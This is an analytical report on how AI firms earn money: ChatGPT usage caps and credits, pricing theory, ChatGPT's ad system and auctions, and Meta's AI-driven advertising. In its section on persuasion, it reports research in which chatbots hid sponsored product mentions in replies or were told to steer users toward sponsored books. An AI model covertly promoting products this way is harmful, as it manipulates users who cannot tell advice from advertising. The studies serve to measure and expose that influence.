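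After a month of complaints, OpenAI reversed the cut. Pro 100 and Pro 500 subscribers got double the limits for their agents, while Plus subscribers got nothing extra. According to OpenAI, Pro 200 subscribers who already had the higher allowance kept it, and only those with the lower one had theirs doubled. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, described this as a doubling of limits on all three Pro plans, which is not quite right for Pro 200.

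By 1 December, Plus subscribers' ordinary chats and Codex drew on one shared allowance, which they could use up as much as "40% faster", according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. If the allowance runs out 1.4 times as fast, the same fee buys about 29 per cent less use. The subscriber quoted in the title had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, and at that pace would have used it all in 28.

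### Credits on top of the fee

A subscriber who reaches a cap can wait, move to a more expensive plan or, for some features, buy credits. Credits are a form of usage-based pricing that applies only to people who exceed their allowance. Light users keep a predictable bill, and the seller no longer loses money on each extra task.

ChatGPT also meters use within the subscription allowance. Fast mode uses up the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, and Ultrafast uses it up at eight times the standard rate on two of OpenAI's models. Subscribers who buy credits for Ultrafast on those two models pay six times the standard rate.

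Fast answers cost more partly because a chip that has to reply quickly can serve fewer people at once. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, modelled a seller with clusters of eight Nvidia chips and found that offering two speeds earned 26 to 66 per cent more profit than the best single speed. The gain came from serving hurried customers on one kind of hardware and patient customers on another. These figures are calculated rather than taken from real sales, but they help explain why OpenAI sells speed separately.

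Coding tools have moved furthest from the fixed fee. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts programmers' code, has its own Copilot, separate from the office assistant. It used to give subscribers a monthly number of "premium requests", each of which counted the same however many tokens it needed. On 1 June 2026 it replaced them with credits based on tokens. GitHub said Copilot had changed over the previous year and now ran far more complex tasks for agents. Counting requests had worked when most were short questions, but a single request could now start an hour of work.

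In April, OpenAI began metering Codex by the token instead of by the message, according to Krauspe's slides, *The Subsidy Era* (2026). According to the same slides, Anthropic tested restricting Claude Code to its Max plans, which start at $100, but ended the test within a day.

Microsoft is now adding usage-based charges to its office assistant too. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that the number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75 per cent in the quarter to September, and that the use of credits for GitHub's agents more than doubled. Microsoft was also preparing to turn on usage-based billing by default for some services under its small-business plan.

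Microsoft gave growth rates but not the amounts customers spent, so the credits may still bring in little compared with seats. But credits give Microsoft a way to earn more from employers that are already customers, even if most office workers never get a seat.

### What economic theory recommends

Pricing is harder because sellers don't know in advance who the heavy users are, but they can offer a menu of plans and let customers sort themselves by choosing one. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, worked out which menu earns a single seller the most profit.

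Their customers differ in how many tasks they have and how much each task is worth to them. Under the paper's assumptions, a single number between 0 and 1, θ, captures both. A customer with a high θ has more to gain from tokens and buys more of them. Each plan has a fixed fee and a price per token, and the best price per token is the seller's cost multiplied by this markup:

markup = θ ÷ (θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ))

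Here F(θ) is the share of customers with a lower θ, and f(θ) measures how many customers are close to θ. The fraction (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ) is large when many customers value the model more than a customer at θ does. The seller wants to charge those customers more, but they can pick a plan meant for lighter users. A high price per token on the light plan deters them from choosing it, because they need many tokens.

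For the customer with the highest θ, the fraction is zero and the markup is 1, so the seller should sell tokens to this heaviest user at cost and take all its profit from the fixed fee.

The paper's own worked example, converted to dollars on an arbitrary scale, gives these plans:

| Customer | Fixed fee | Price per token | Cost of the tokens used | Total paid | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
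| Light (θ = 0.4) | $3.33 | 4 × cost | $1.00 | $7.33 | $6.33 |
| Medium (θ = 0.5) | $8.33 | 2 × cost | $6.25 | $20.83 | $14.58 |
| Heaviest (θ = 1) | $70.83 | cost | $587.50 | $658.33 | $70.83 |

The heaviest customer pays the most in total but the least per token. The paper's abstract mentions "higher markups for more intensive users", but in the derivation the markup per token falls with heavier use and the fixed fee rises. The seller also does best by setting prices too high for anyone with a θ below one third, a group that makes up 56 per cent of potential customers in this example.

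In a March 2026 revision of the paper, Bergemann and colleagues described the best plans more simply. The customer pays for a budget and spends it on tokens priced at cost. The light customer, for example, would pay $7.33 for tokens that cost the seller $1. The budget caps what each subscriber can cost the seller, so a heavy user can't cause a loss. ChatGPT's allowances can prevent losses in much the same way if OpenAI sets them low enough.

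In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin listed three kinds of plan that can be best for the seller: a prepaid wallet of credits, a commitment to spend a minimum amount in return for cheaper tokens, and a fixed fee plus a charge for usage. Anthropic's discounts for multi-year contracts resemble the second, and Microsoft's seats with metered credits resemble the third. Smolin also said that when cheap open-source models attract the lightest users, the seller should cut prices in the middle of its range to keep other users from switching too.

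The theory supports OpenAI's old discount for heavy users better than its attempt to remove that discount, as long as the fee covers the cost of the allowance. Only OpenAI knows whether the fee covered that cost.

The theory also depends on customers knowing what each plan contains. McNeal noted that OpenAI has not revealed the exact allowances on its Pro plans, and how much work an allowance covers depends on the model, the length of the conversation and other settings. Customers who can't predict when they will run out can't reliably choose the right plan. Some will buy too little and be angry, while others will pay for capacity they never use, which is profitable for OpenAI at least until they notice.

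### Will subscribers pay more or leave?

OpenAI does not publish how many subscribers cancel, so the evidence is indirect. Paying subscribers increased by about 70 per cent while OpenAI was changing its limits, which makes a mass departure unlikely, although the total can grow even if many people leave, as long as more join. It is also too early to see any effect of the shared allowance, since OpenAI announced the 100 million figure on 2 December, when subscribers had only just begun to complain.

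Complaints about caps are a poor guide to lost profit, because the people who reach a cap are mostly heavy users. In the worked example, the seller gains when heavy users leave, unless they were paying extra for their use. OpenAI's retreat on Pro 200 suggests that it values heavy users for other reasons. Many are probably programmers, who can switch to Claude Code and may influence what their employers buy.

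By contrast, the seller in the example loses $15 a month when a light user cancels. Light users rarely reach a cap, but they may decide the free version is good enough, as eleven out of twelve ChatGPT users already have.

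## ChatGPT: selling advertising beside answers

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from the eleven in twelve ChatGPT users who pay nothing. The company began testing ads in February 2026, and by early December its ad sales had reached an annual rate of $2 billion to $3 billion. Those sales have grown fast but are still small compared with OpenAI's other income, and each free user brings in only a few cents a week.

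### From a last resort to 89 countries

In May 2024, Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of advertising as a last resort. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would bring ads to ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that the company still described subscriptions as its long-term priority.

Press reports in December 2025 had suggested that OpenAI's models might favour sponsored content in their answers. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, responded on the day of the announcement that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to PPC Land, an online advertising news site.

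| 2026 | Where and how OpenAI sold ads | Run rate of ad revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Test in the United States | – |
| Late March | About to expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand | about $100 million |
| May | Self-service buying and payment by the click | – |
| 31 August | More than 40 countries | $1 billion |
| 21 October | 89 countries | – |
| Before the holidays | | $2 billion |
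| After 30 November | | $3 billion |

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's announcements, including *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The March figure is a press estimate repeated in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations.

### Why Cyber Monday makes a poor run rate

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the last two figures in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), the jump from $2 billion to $3 billion followed Cyber Monday, one of the year's busiest days for online shopping. Shops compete hard for customers on such days, so they bid more for the same ad space.

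A run rate of $2 billion is about $5.5 million a day, and $3 billion is about $8.2 million. If OpenAI earned the higher amount on 30 days of the year and the lower amount on the rest, its ad revenue for the year would be only $2.1 billion. Ad revenue may well still pass $3 billion in 2027, because the run rate had already doubled between August and the start of the holidays, which is much better evidence of growth than the peak.

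Ad revenue for 2026 will be far lower than the $3 billion run rate. It would total about $0.9 billion if the run rate rose in a straight line between the reported figures and stays at $3 billion through December. That is 2.6 per cent of the roughly $35 billion in revenue OpenAI has projected for the year.

OpenAI's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Ads were therefore 6 per cent of the total at their holiday pace and 4 per cent at their ordinary one. They were growing quickly but were too small to make up for weakness elsewhere.

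The gap is wider with Google, which earned about $295 billion from advertising in 2025, a rate of $3 billion in less than four days.

Google launched AdWords in 2000 and first had more than $1 billion of revenue in 2003, whereas ChatGPT's ads reached a $1 billion run rate in under 200 days. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, concluded that the two cases were not really the same. One difference is that OpenAI already had about a billion weekly users when it started selling ads, and it sold them to businesses that had been buying clicks for two decades.

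### How an ad gets into a conversation

OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. It excludes anyone who says they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). When the test began, OpenAI kept ads away from topics including health, mental health and politics.

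EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) described how ChatGPT's ad system chooses ads when a user asks, for example, what to cook for a shared dinner. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model trained for the task then processes the chat and selects candidate ads. Further checks remove ads that break a rule, repeat another ad or come from an advertiser whose budget has run out.

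An auction picks the ad and sets its price. The ad appears below the answer with a label, and a separate model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. If the ad system is slow, ChatGPT answers without waiting for it.

Advertisers can describe the conversations they want to appear in, but OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says these "context hints" come with no guarantee. The system also uses past chats to choose ads if the user allows it. A person who mentioned having three children in an earlier chat could see an ad for family-sized meal kits without mentioning the children in the current one.

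In October, OpenAI added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, as it announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). It has also tested showing several advertisers in one ad unit, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI doesn't have enough advertisers to fill ChatGPT's ad space. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* described agreements with two companies whose software many advertisers already use to buy ads elsewhere. For now, ad revenue growth probably depends more on attracting advertisers than on attracting users.

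### What advertisers bid and what they pay

Advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click. They can also ask OpenAI to look for people likely to buy something, though they usually still pay per click rather than per purchase. OpenAI's help page suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click.

The page describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" but gives no formula. In the usual version, each ad gets a score equal to its bid multiplied by the chance that the user clicks. The ad with the highest score wins, and the advertiser pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score:

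price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's chance of a click

Here is an invented auction for the user planning a dinner:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal kits | $5 | 1% | 5 cents |
| Grocery delivery | $4 | 2% | 8 cents |
| Kitchen knives | $3 | 1% | 3 cents |

The grocery firm wins even though the meal-kit firm bid more. The grocery firm pays $2.50 a click (5 cents ÷ 2 per cent), so OpenAI earns an average of 5 cents each time it shows the ad. If OpenAI ignored relevance, the meal-kit firm would win and pay the next-highest bid, $4 a click. But only one user in a hundred would click, so OpenAI would earn an average of 4 cents. In this example, showing the more relevant ad earns OpenAI more and probably annoys users less.

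The winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so an advertiser has no reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. When one unit holds several ads, however, an advertiser can sometimes do better by bidding less and taking a cheaper position.

OpenAI began replacing these maximum bids in November, according to *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* (Southern, 2026). The advertiser instead names an average cost. With a target of $4, for example, it might pay $3 for some clicks and $5 for others. This is easier for a small business that doesn't know what to bid. But OpenAI then decides how much each advertiser bids in an auction that it also runs, so advertisers have to trust it more.

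### What advertisers find out about users

OpenAI promises that advertisers never see anyone's chats, memories or personal details and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

An advertiser can still learn something about a person who clicks its ad. If a removal firm asks to appear in conversations about moving to Canada, it can guess that most people who arrive through the ad were discussing such a move. The firm can also put a tag in the link to identify which ad a visitor came from. Its guess will sometimes be wrong, because the hints it gives don't guarantee where an ad appears.

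OpenAI gets more detailed information from advertisers than it gives them. Many advertisers install OpenAI's "Pixel", code that reports what people do on the advertiser's website after clicking an ad. OpenAI can then learn which conversations tend to lead to a purchase, which helps it choose ads and charge more for them.

### What a free user brings in, and what one costs

Ad revenue of $3 billion a year comes to $2.73 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who pay nothing, or 23 cents a month. At the $2 billion pace, it is 15 cents a month. The average for people who see ads must be higher, since many users are too young to be shown them or live in countries where OpenAI doesn't sell them.

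OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of serving a free user, so any estimate is rough. According to leaked billing figures that the technology writer Ed Zitron published in November 2025, OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference in the first nine months of that year, when ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users. That works out at about $1.40 per user per month. But that spending includes serving paying subscribers and business customers, who use far more computing power than the average free user, so the figure for a free user is lower.

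Ad revenue can also be measured per message. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reported that 700 million users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, or 111 a month each. Ad revenue of 23 cents a month per user is therefore about a fifth of a cent per message. If Anthropic's ratio of serving costs to revenue applies, a short question on Opus 5.5 costs almost exactly the same amount to answer (15 per cent of the 1.4-cent list price).

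The close match is a coincidence. Free users mostly get smaller models than Opus, which would lower the cost of serving them, but long conversations and web searches would raise it. The two estimates suggest that ad revenue at its holiday pace covers between a sixth and all of the cost of computing for free users, leaving little or nothing for research and salaries.

The ads may also earn money by leading free users to subscribe. A user who upgrades to Plus to avoid them pays $20 a month, as much as ads bring in from 88 free users.

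### Selling words inside an answer

OpenAI keeps ads below ChatGPT's answers, which avoids the difficult problem of pricing product mentions inside them. Unlike the fixed number of slots on a search page, the places for these mentions don't exist until the model writes the answer, and a mention can be worth a lot or nothing depending on the words around it.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting et al., 2023) proposes an auction for every token (a word or part of a word). Each advertiser supplies its own language model, which gives the advertiser's preferred probabilities for the next token. The platform combines these probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids, and draws a token from the result.

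Take two invented hotels, Alpha and Beta, and an answer that so far reads "For a quiet week in Hawaii, try". Alpha's model gives the word "Alpha" a probability of 80 per cent and the neutral word "a" 20 per cent. Beta's model does the same for "Beta". Alpha bids 3 cents and Beta bids 1 cent, so a simple weighted average counts Alpha's wishes three times as much:

| Next word | Alpha's model | Beta's model | Combined, 3 to 1 |
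|---|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| "Beta" | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| "a" | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The platform draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks "Alpha" if the number is below Alpha's combined probability. As in a second-price auction, the winner pays only the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose the draw is 0.5 and "Alpha" wins. Its probability would be exactly 50 per cent at a bid of 1.67 cents, so any higher bid would also have won. The hotel therefore pays 1.67 cents instead of the 3 cents it bid.

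Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, pointed out two weaknesses. A later word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of the words an advertiser has paid for, so Alpha could pay for its name and see it appear in "Alpha is not worth the money". Advertisers can also cheat by submitting a model that exaggerates their preferences. If Beta's model gave "Beta" a probability of 100 per cent instead of 80, the word's combined probability would rise from 20 to 25 per cent without a higher bid.

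It is simpler to hold the auction before the model starts writing. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi et al., 2024) describes a system that retrieves suitable ads, runs an auction for each section of the answer, and gives the winning ad to the model to write into the text. Each advertiser submits only a bid, so it has no model to exaggerate. The system picks the winner at random, with each ad's chance proportional to its score. In the dinner example, the grocery firm would win half the time, the meal-kit firm 31 per cent of the time and the knife maker 19 per cent. Without the randomness, the grocery firm would win every section.

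The drawback is that the auction has to judge an ad's relevance before the answer exists. A platform could instead generate several answers first and let advertisers bid on those, but four answers take roughly four times as much computing as one. *LERA* (2026) suggests a compromise in which a quick search narrows down the ads and a language model then estimates how well each remaining ad fits.

ChatGPT's ad system runs a search, a language model and then an auction, in much the same order as Hajiaghayi's design. But it leaves out the design's last step, which puts the winning ad into the answer itself.

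### Whether people notice, and whether it sways them

An ad inside an answer can influence people who never realise it is there, so a good experiment should measure influence and awareness separately. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) does this in two experiments, in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. Some used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first, or the same chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose them. Comparing the two chatbots separates the effect of persuasion from that of position. The researchers also offered participants $1 in place of the book, to see whether they really wanted it, and tested a version with a warning and "Sponsored" labels.

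In an earlier and smaller experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang et al., 2024), 179 people used chatbots, some of which worked personalised product mentions into their replies. Participants struggled to spot the ads and preferred replies with hidden ads to replies without any. When they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. The experiment measured opinions rather than purchases, but it suggests that chatbot companies may be tempted to hide ads.

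Models will promote products if their operator tells them to, but users can counter this by asking for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve models, with 100 trials of each experiment per model, and found that a request of about thirty tokens was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations. But a user has to suspect the chatbot first, and most of Tang's participants did not suspect it.

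None of this research measures the kind of ad OpenAI sells, which is labelled, appears below the answer, and is not chosen by the model that writes the answer. The evidence on those ads comes from OpenAI itself, which reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in March and said users rarely dismissed ads, but gave no numbers. A low dismissal rate is hard to interpret, because people who ignore an ad don't dismiss it either.

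### Anthropic's promise and a resignation

On 4 February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations and paid influence on answers, but left itself room to revisit the policy if it explained why. Its Super Bowl commercials that week showed people asking for advice and getting a sales pitch partway through. One man who wanted to talk to his mother more easily was told about a dating site for meeting older women.

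Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had promised never to run ads the way they showed. He had a point, since the ads that OpenAI began testing the day after the game appeared below the answers. He also argued that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who couldn't pay for a subscription.

Keeping the promise costs Anthropic little, because it earns most of its money from businesses that pay by use and has far fewer free users to pay for. To make the same promise, OpenAI would have to give up selling ads to an audience of 1.1 billion people. Each company's principles happen to fit its customers, though that doesn't make Anthropic insincere.

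Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the test began and explained why in the New York Times. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and didn't object to all advertising. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its rules, but worried that the money would later push the company to break them, using what people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs. She suggested other ways to pay for free access, such as a surcharge on businesses that profit from AI. She also suggested independent control over how companies use people's data.

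OpenAI answers that the free version has to be paid for somehow, and that anyone who dislikes ads can upgrade or accept fewer messages. This is a reasonable case for having ads, but a weaker reply to Hitzig, who asked what would make OpenAI keep its rules once it depended on the revenue. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digiday about a similar conflict between keeping users' trust and serving advertisers, which he called the "dual-alignment problem".

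OpenAI says it has so far kept ads separate from answers. But ads are still only 4 to 6 per cent of its revenue, so it would gain little by mixing them. In August it said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. In advertising, "native" usually means an ad that looks like the content around it.

### Advertisers who see no results

Several days before OpenAI announced that ChatGPT ads had reached $1 billion, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI's announcement included a counterexample, an online shop whose ads brought in three times as much in sales as it spent on them over 28 days.

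The shop can still lose money on ads that bring in $3 of sales for every $1 spent. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, those $3 of sales leave it with 90 cents, 10 cents less than the ads cost. It needs a margin of more than a third to make money on them. Some of those buyers might also have found the shop without the ad. To measure how much the ads add to sales, the shop would have to hide them from a random group of users and compare that group's purchases with those of users who could see the ads.

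The price of a click makes these ads harder to justify for cheap products. At $2.50 a click, an advertiser pays $125 for each sale if one visitor in fifty buys something. That can work for a sofa or a software contract, but not for a $30 box of groceries unless the customer keeps ordering for months.

By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT. That total includes those that ran one campaign and stopped, and OpenAI hasn't said how many ran another.

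## Meta and Google: spending on AI to sell more advertising

Unlike OpenAI, which is building an advertising business around an AI product, Meta is adding AI to the advertising business it already has. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and its advertising business brought in $63.1 billion from July to September 2026. Google uses AI to choose ads in Search, but its AI also answers questions that used to send people to a page of links and ads. Advertisers don't pay either company separately for this AI, so their accounts don't show how much it earns.

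### Impressions and prices

An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. Ad revenue on a social network is:

revenue = impressions × price per impression

A model that picks more interesting posts and videos keeps people scrolling, so the company can show them more ads. Advertisers also pay more for each ad when a model better predicts who will buy something.

Suppose a shop will pay up to $20 in advertising for each sale. If 10,000 impressions lead to five sales, those impressions are worth $100 to the shop, or 1 cent each. If a better model shows the ad to people who are more likely to buy, the same number of impressions might lead to six sales and be worth $120. Meta can then charge up to 20 per cent more per impression while the shop pays the same per sale.

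In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's ad impressions rose by 10 per cent and its average price per ad by 14 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Together, these increases would raise ad revenue by about 25 per cent, close to the 26 per cent Meta reported. Ad revenue had also grown by 26 per cent a year earlier, but impressions rose by 14 per cent and the average price by 10 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*.

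Meta had 3 per cent more daily users than a year before, and each saw about 7 per cent more ads on average. Some of that increase may come from better recommendations, but Meta can also show more ads per minute of scrolling, which doesn't require AI.

### How Meta chooses an ad

Meta has to pick from an enormous number of ads in a fraction of a second, so it works in stages. A system called Andromeda first selects ads that might suit the user. Other models then estimate how likely the user is to click on each of these ads or buy something, and Meta uses these estimates in an auction much like ChatGPT's.

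The models that make these estimates learn from a much larger one, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Meta used to have separate prediction systems for Facebook, Instagram and Reels (its short videos). GEM learns from all three together and passes what it learns to hundreds of smaller models that are fast enough to choose ads in real time, according to *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (Rijo, 2026). What someone watches on Instagram can therefore help Meta choose better ads for them on Facebook.

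GEM borrows methods from language models. It learns from sequences of hundreds to tens of thousands of user actions, along with information such as the user's location and the content of the ad. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reported that in 12 months the company had quadrupled the computation it used to train GEM. It had also doubled the efficiency of its chips, so it needed only about twice as much chip capacity.

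### Letting a model write the ads

Generated ads also help by saving advertisers the cost of writing and designing their own. A small shop that could afford to make only one ad can try twenty and keep the best. It may spend some of the savings on more impressions, and businesses that never advertised before may join the auction and push up prices.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that Meta has used in three large projects. A language model proposes variations on ads that people wrote. A second model, trained on past results, ranks the variations and guides another round of writing. The system then shows the best candidates to real users and moves traffic away from the weaker ones as results come in. The live test is necessary because the second model is often not accurate enough to pick the winner by itself.

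Nearly 10 million advertisers used Meta's AI tools for making ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%*). But under terms that took effect on 30 October, advertisers are solely responsible for the changes Meta's AI makes to their ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). They therefore bear the risk if the AI makes a false claim about a product. Checking every version of an ad would use up some of the time the tools save.

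### A quarter with a $9.9 billion legal charge

Meta's operating profit fell by 37 per cent in the third quarter, mostly because of a settlement with American states over social media's effect on teenagers' mental health. The table separates that charge from other costs because AI did not cause it. The figures come from Meta (2026), Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) and *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

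| Meta, July to September, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 64.6 | +26% |
| Costs without the settlement | 30.7 | 41.7 | +36% |
| Operating profit without the settlement | 20.5 | 22.9 | +11% |
| Operating profit as reported | 20.5 | 13.0 | −37% |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 34.9 | +80% |
| Free cash flow | +10.6 | −2.1 | |

Even without the settlement, higher costs would still have taken up about 82 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, and Meta's operating margin would have fallen from 40 to 35 per cent instead of to 20. In January, Meta had said it expected most of the year's growth in expenses to come from infrastructure, including depreciation and rented cloud computing. So spending on AI is already reducing Meta's margin, though by much less than the reported profit suggests.

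The settlement probably took little cash in the quarter, because Meta will pay most of it in instalments over ten years. The swing to negative free cash flow came entirely from capital expenditure, which rose by $15.5 billion from a year earlier, while operations brought in about $2.8 billion more. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, almost double the 2025 total.

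Meta had $454.5 billion of commitments that it couldn't cancel, most of them for AI infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). That is about 21 months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Meta has almost no contracted future revenue to offset these commitments, because advertisers can generally stop buying ads whenever they like.

Legal bills could also leave Meta with less cash for data centres. On the day Meta reported its results, a judge in New Mexico imposed a separate $25 billion penalty over privacy claims, with interest of 15 per cent a year. Meta is appealing, and has set aside an undisclosed amount. It also plans to create non-voting shares in January 2027, which The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) described as a way to raise cash while protecting Mark Zuckerberg's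 control of the company.

### What Meta credits to its models

Meta has published many estimates of what AI does for its ads. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or an app installation.

| Published | Gain Meta attributed to its ad models |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook in the second quarter |
| January 2026 | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook and over 1% more conversions on Instagram |
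| Mid-October 2026 | 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click rate across its apps, from GEM |
| 28 October 2026 | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter |

The last row comes from Hutchinson's *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (2026), and the others from Rijo's article on GEM. Rijo noted that Meta did not give a starting point or a period for the 18.9 per cent gain in its October post on GEM. Meta also did not explain whether the figure came from live experiments or from testing the model on old data. A gain since GEM began in 2025 would be much less impressive than the same gain over a few months.

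Other companies have described their tests in more detail. *GPR* (2025) reports A/B tests, which compare results between users randomly given a new system and users given the old one. The tests were run on Weixin Channels, a Chinese video service with hundreds of millions of users, where a single generative model replaced a chain of older ones. In its first full launch, advertisers' spending rose by 3.29 per cent and the value of the resulting sales by 2.11 per cent. The platform's advertising revenue therefore grew slightly faster than its advertisers' sales, and advertisers got about 1 per cent less in sales for each dollar they spent.

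*Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports a revenue gain of 3.07 per cent over a system already in use. About 1.4 percentage points of that came from making the model bigger.

Gains of 2 or 3 per cent are much smaller than Meta's, but a company can launch several improvements a year. Four gains of 3 per cent compound to nearly 13 per cent.

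A/B tests can also exaggerate the gain when advertisers have fixed budgets. An advertiser with $1,000 to spend might spend $500 on each group of users if both groups had the same system. If the new system finds more good matches for one group, $600 might go to that group and $400 to the other. The test would show 50 per cent more revenue from the group with the new system, but the advertiser would still spend $1,000, so the platform would earn nothing extra unless the better results persuaded the advertiser to raise the budget.

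### How much of the growth came from AI

In July 2026, Zuckerberg argued that faster revenue growth showed Meta's AI investments were paying off, but not everyone agreed (Adams, 2026, *Meta touts industry-leading ad revenue growth, but AI unease rises*). The growth alone is weak evidence because other things also affect ad revenue. Online shops were the largest source of Meta's ad growth in the third quarter, and they may have had more to spend. A weaker dollar also raises the dollar value of foreign revenue, and Meta expected exchange rates to add about 4 percentage points to growth in the first quarter.

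Meta's price per ad rose by 12 per cent in the second quarter, according to Meta (2026). If conversions per impression rose by the 15.7 per cent Meta claimed for Facebook, better prediction could explain the entire price rise, and advertisers would still have paid about 3 per cent less per conversion. This estimate is the most favourable reading, because it applies Facebook's figure to all of Meta's apps and assumes that the ads caused the sales.

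One per cent of Meta's ad revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $0.5 billion. If AI caused the whole 14 per cent rise in prices since then, it added about $7 billion to the latest quarter, or $28 billion at an annual rate. If AI caused only 3 percentage points of the rise, as in one good launch, it added $1.5 billion, or $6 billion at an annual rate. Depreciation on $140 billion of equipment that lasts five and a half years is about $25 billion a year. The high estimate would cover that, but the low one would cover only about a quarter of it.

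PPC Land also reported that by late 2025, advertisers were spending $60 billion a year through Meta's AI-powered ad tools. That figure doesn't measure AI's contribution, because many of those advertisers would have bought ads with the older tools anyway.

### Ads or more capable models

Meta grew at the same rate in the third quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, although it spent 80 per cent more on equipment. The extra spending may be bringing smaller returns, or much of it may have little to do with ads.

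GEM trains on "several thousand" GPUs. If that means 5,000 chips at $100,000 each (both numbers are guesses), the cluster cost $500 million, less than half a per cent of Meta's capital expenditure for 2026. An improvement of 1.4 per cent, like the one from the larger models in the A/B test above, would bring Meta about $0.9 billion a quarter, so the cluster would pay for itself in two months. When Meta (2025) first described GEM, it wrote of scaling up the training "at an attractive ROI" (return on investment), and these estimates make that easy to believe.

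Choosing ads and posts for 3.64 billion people a day takes many more machines than training does. In January 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said most of that year's capital expenditure would go to the core business, meaning the apps and their ads. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025. Its results don't show how much of that went to the core business, but if it was $40 billion and grew by half in 2026, it would reach $60 billion, leaving around $80 billion of that year's capital expenditure for everything else.

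Much of the rest probably goes to general-purpose models that compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant, in September and released Muse Wonder, its first model at the frontier of the field, in October. Meta has to recover this spending from products that hardly bring in any money yet, so the success of its ads is not good evidence that the spending will pay off.

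### Assistants, subscriptions and spare chips

Meta's AI assistant can earn the company money without showing any ads itself. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people tell the assistant to choose the posts and ads they see in its apps. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. People who use the assistant can't opt out, but Meta initially excluded users in Britain, the European Union and South Korea. It also promised not to use conversations about religion, health, politics and some other sensitive subjects for ads.

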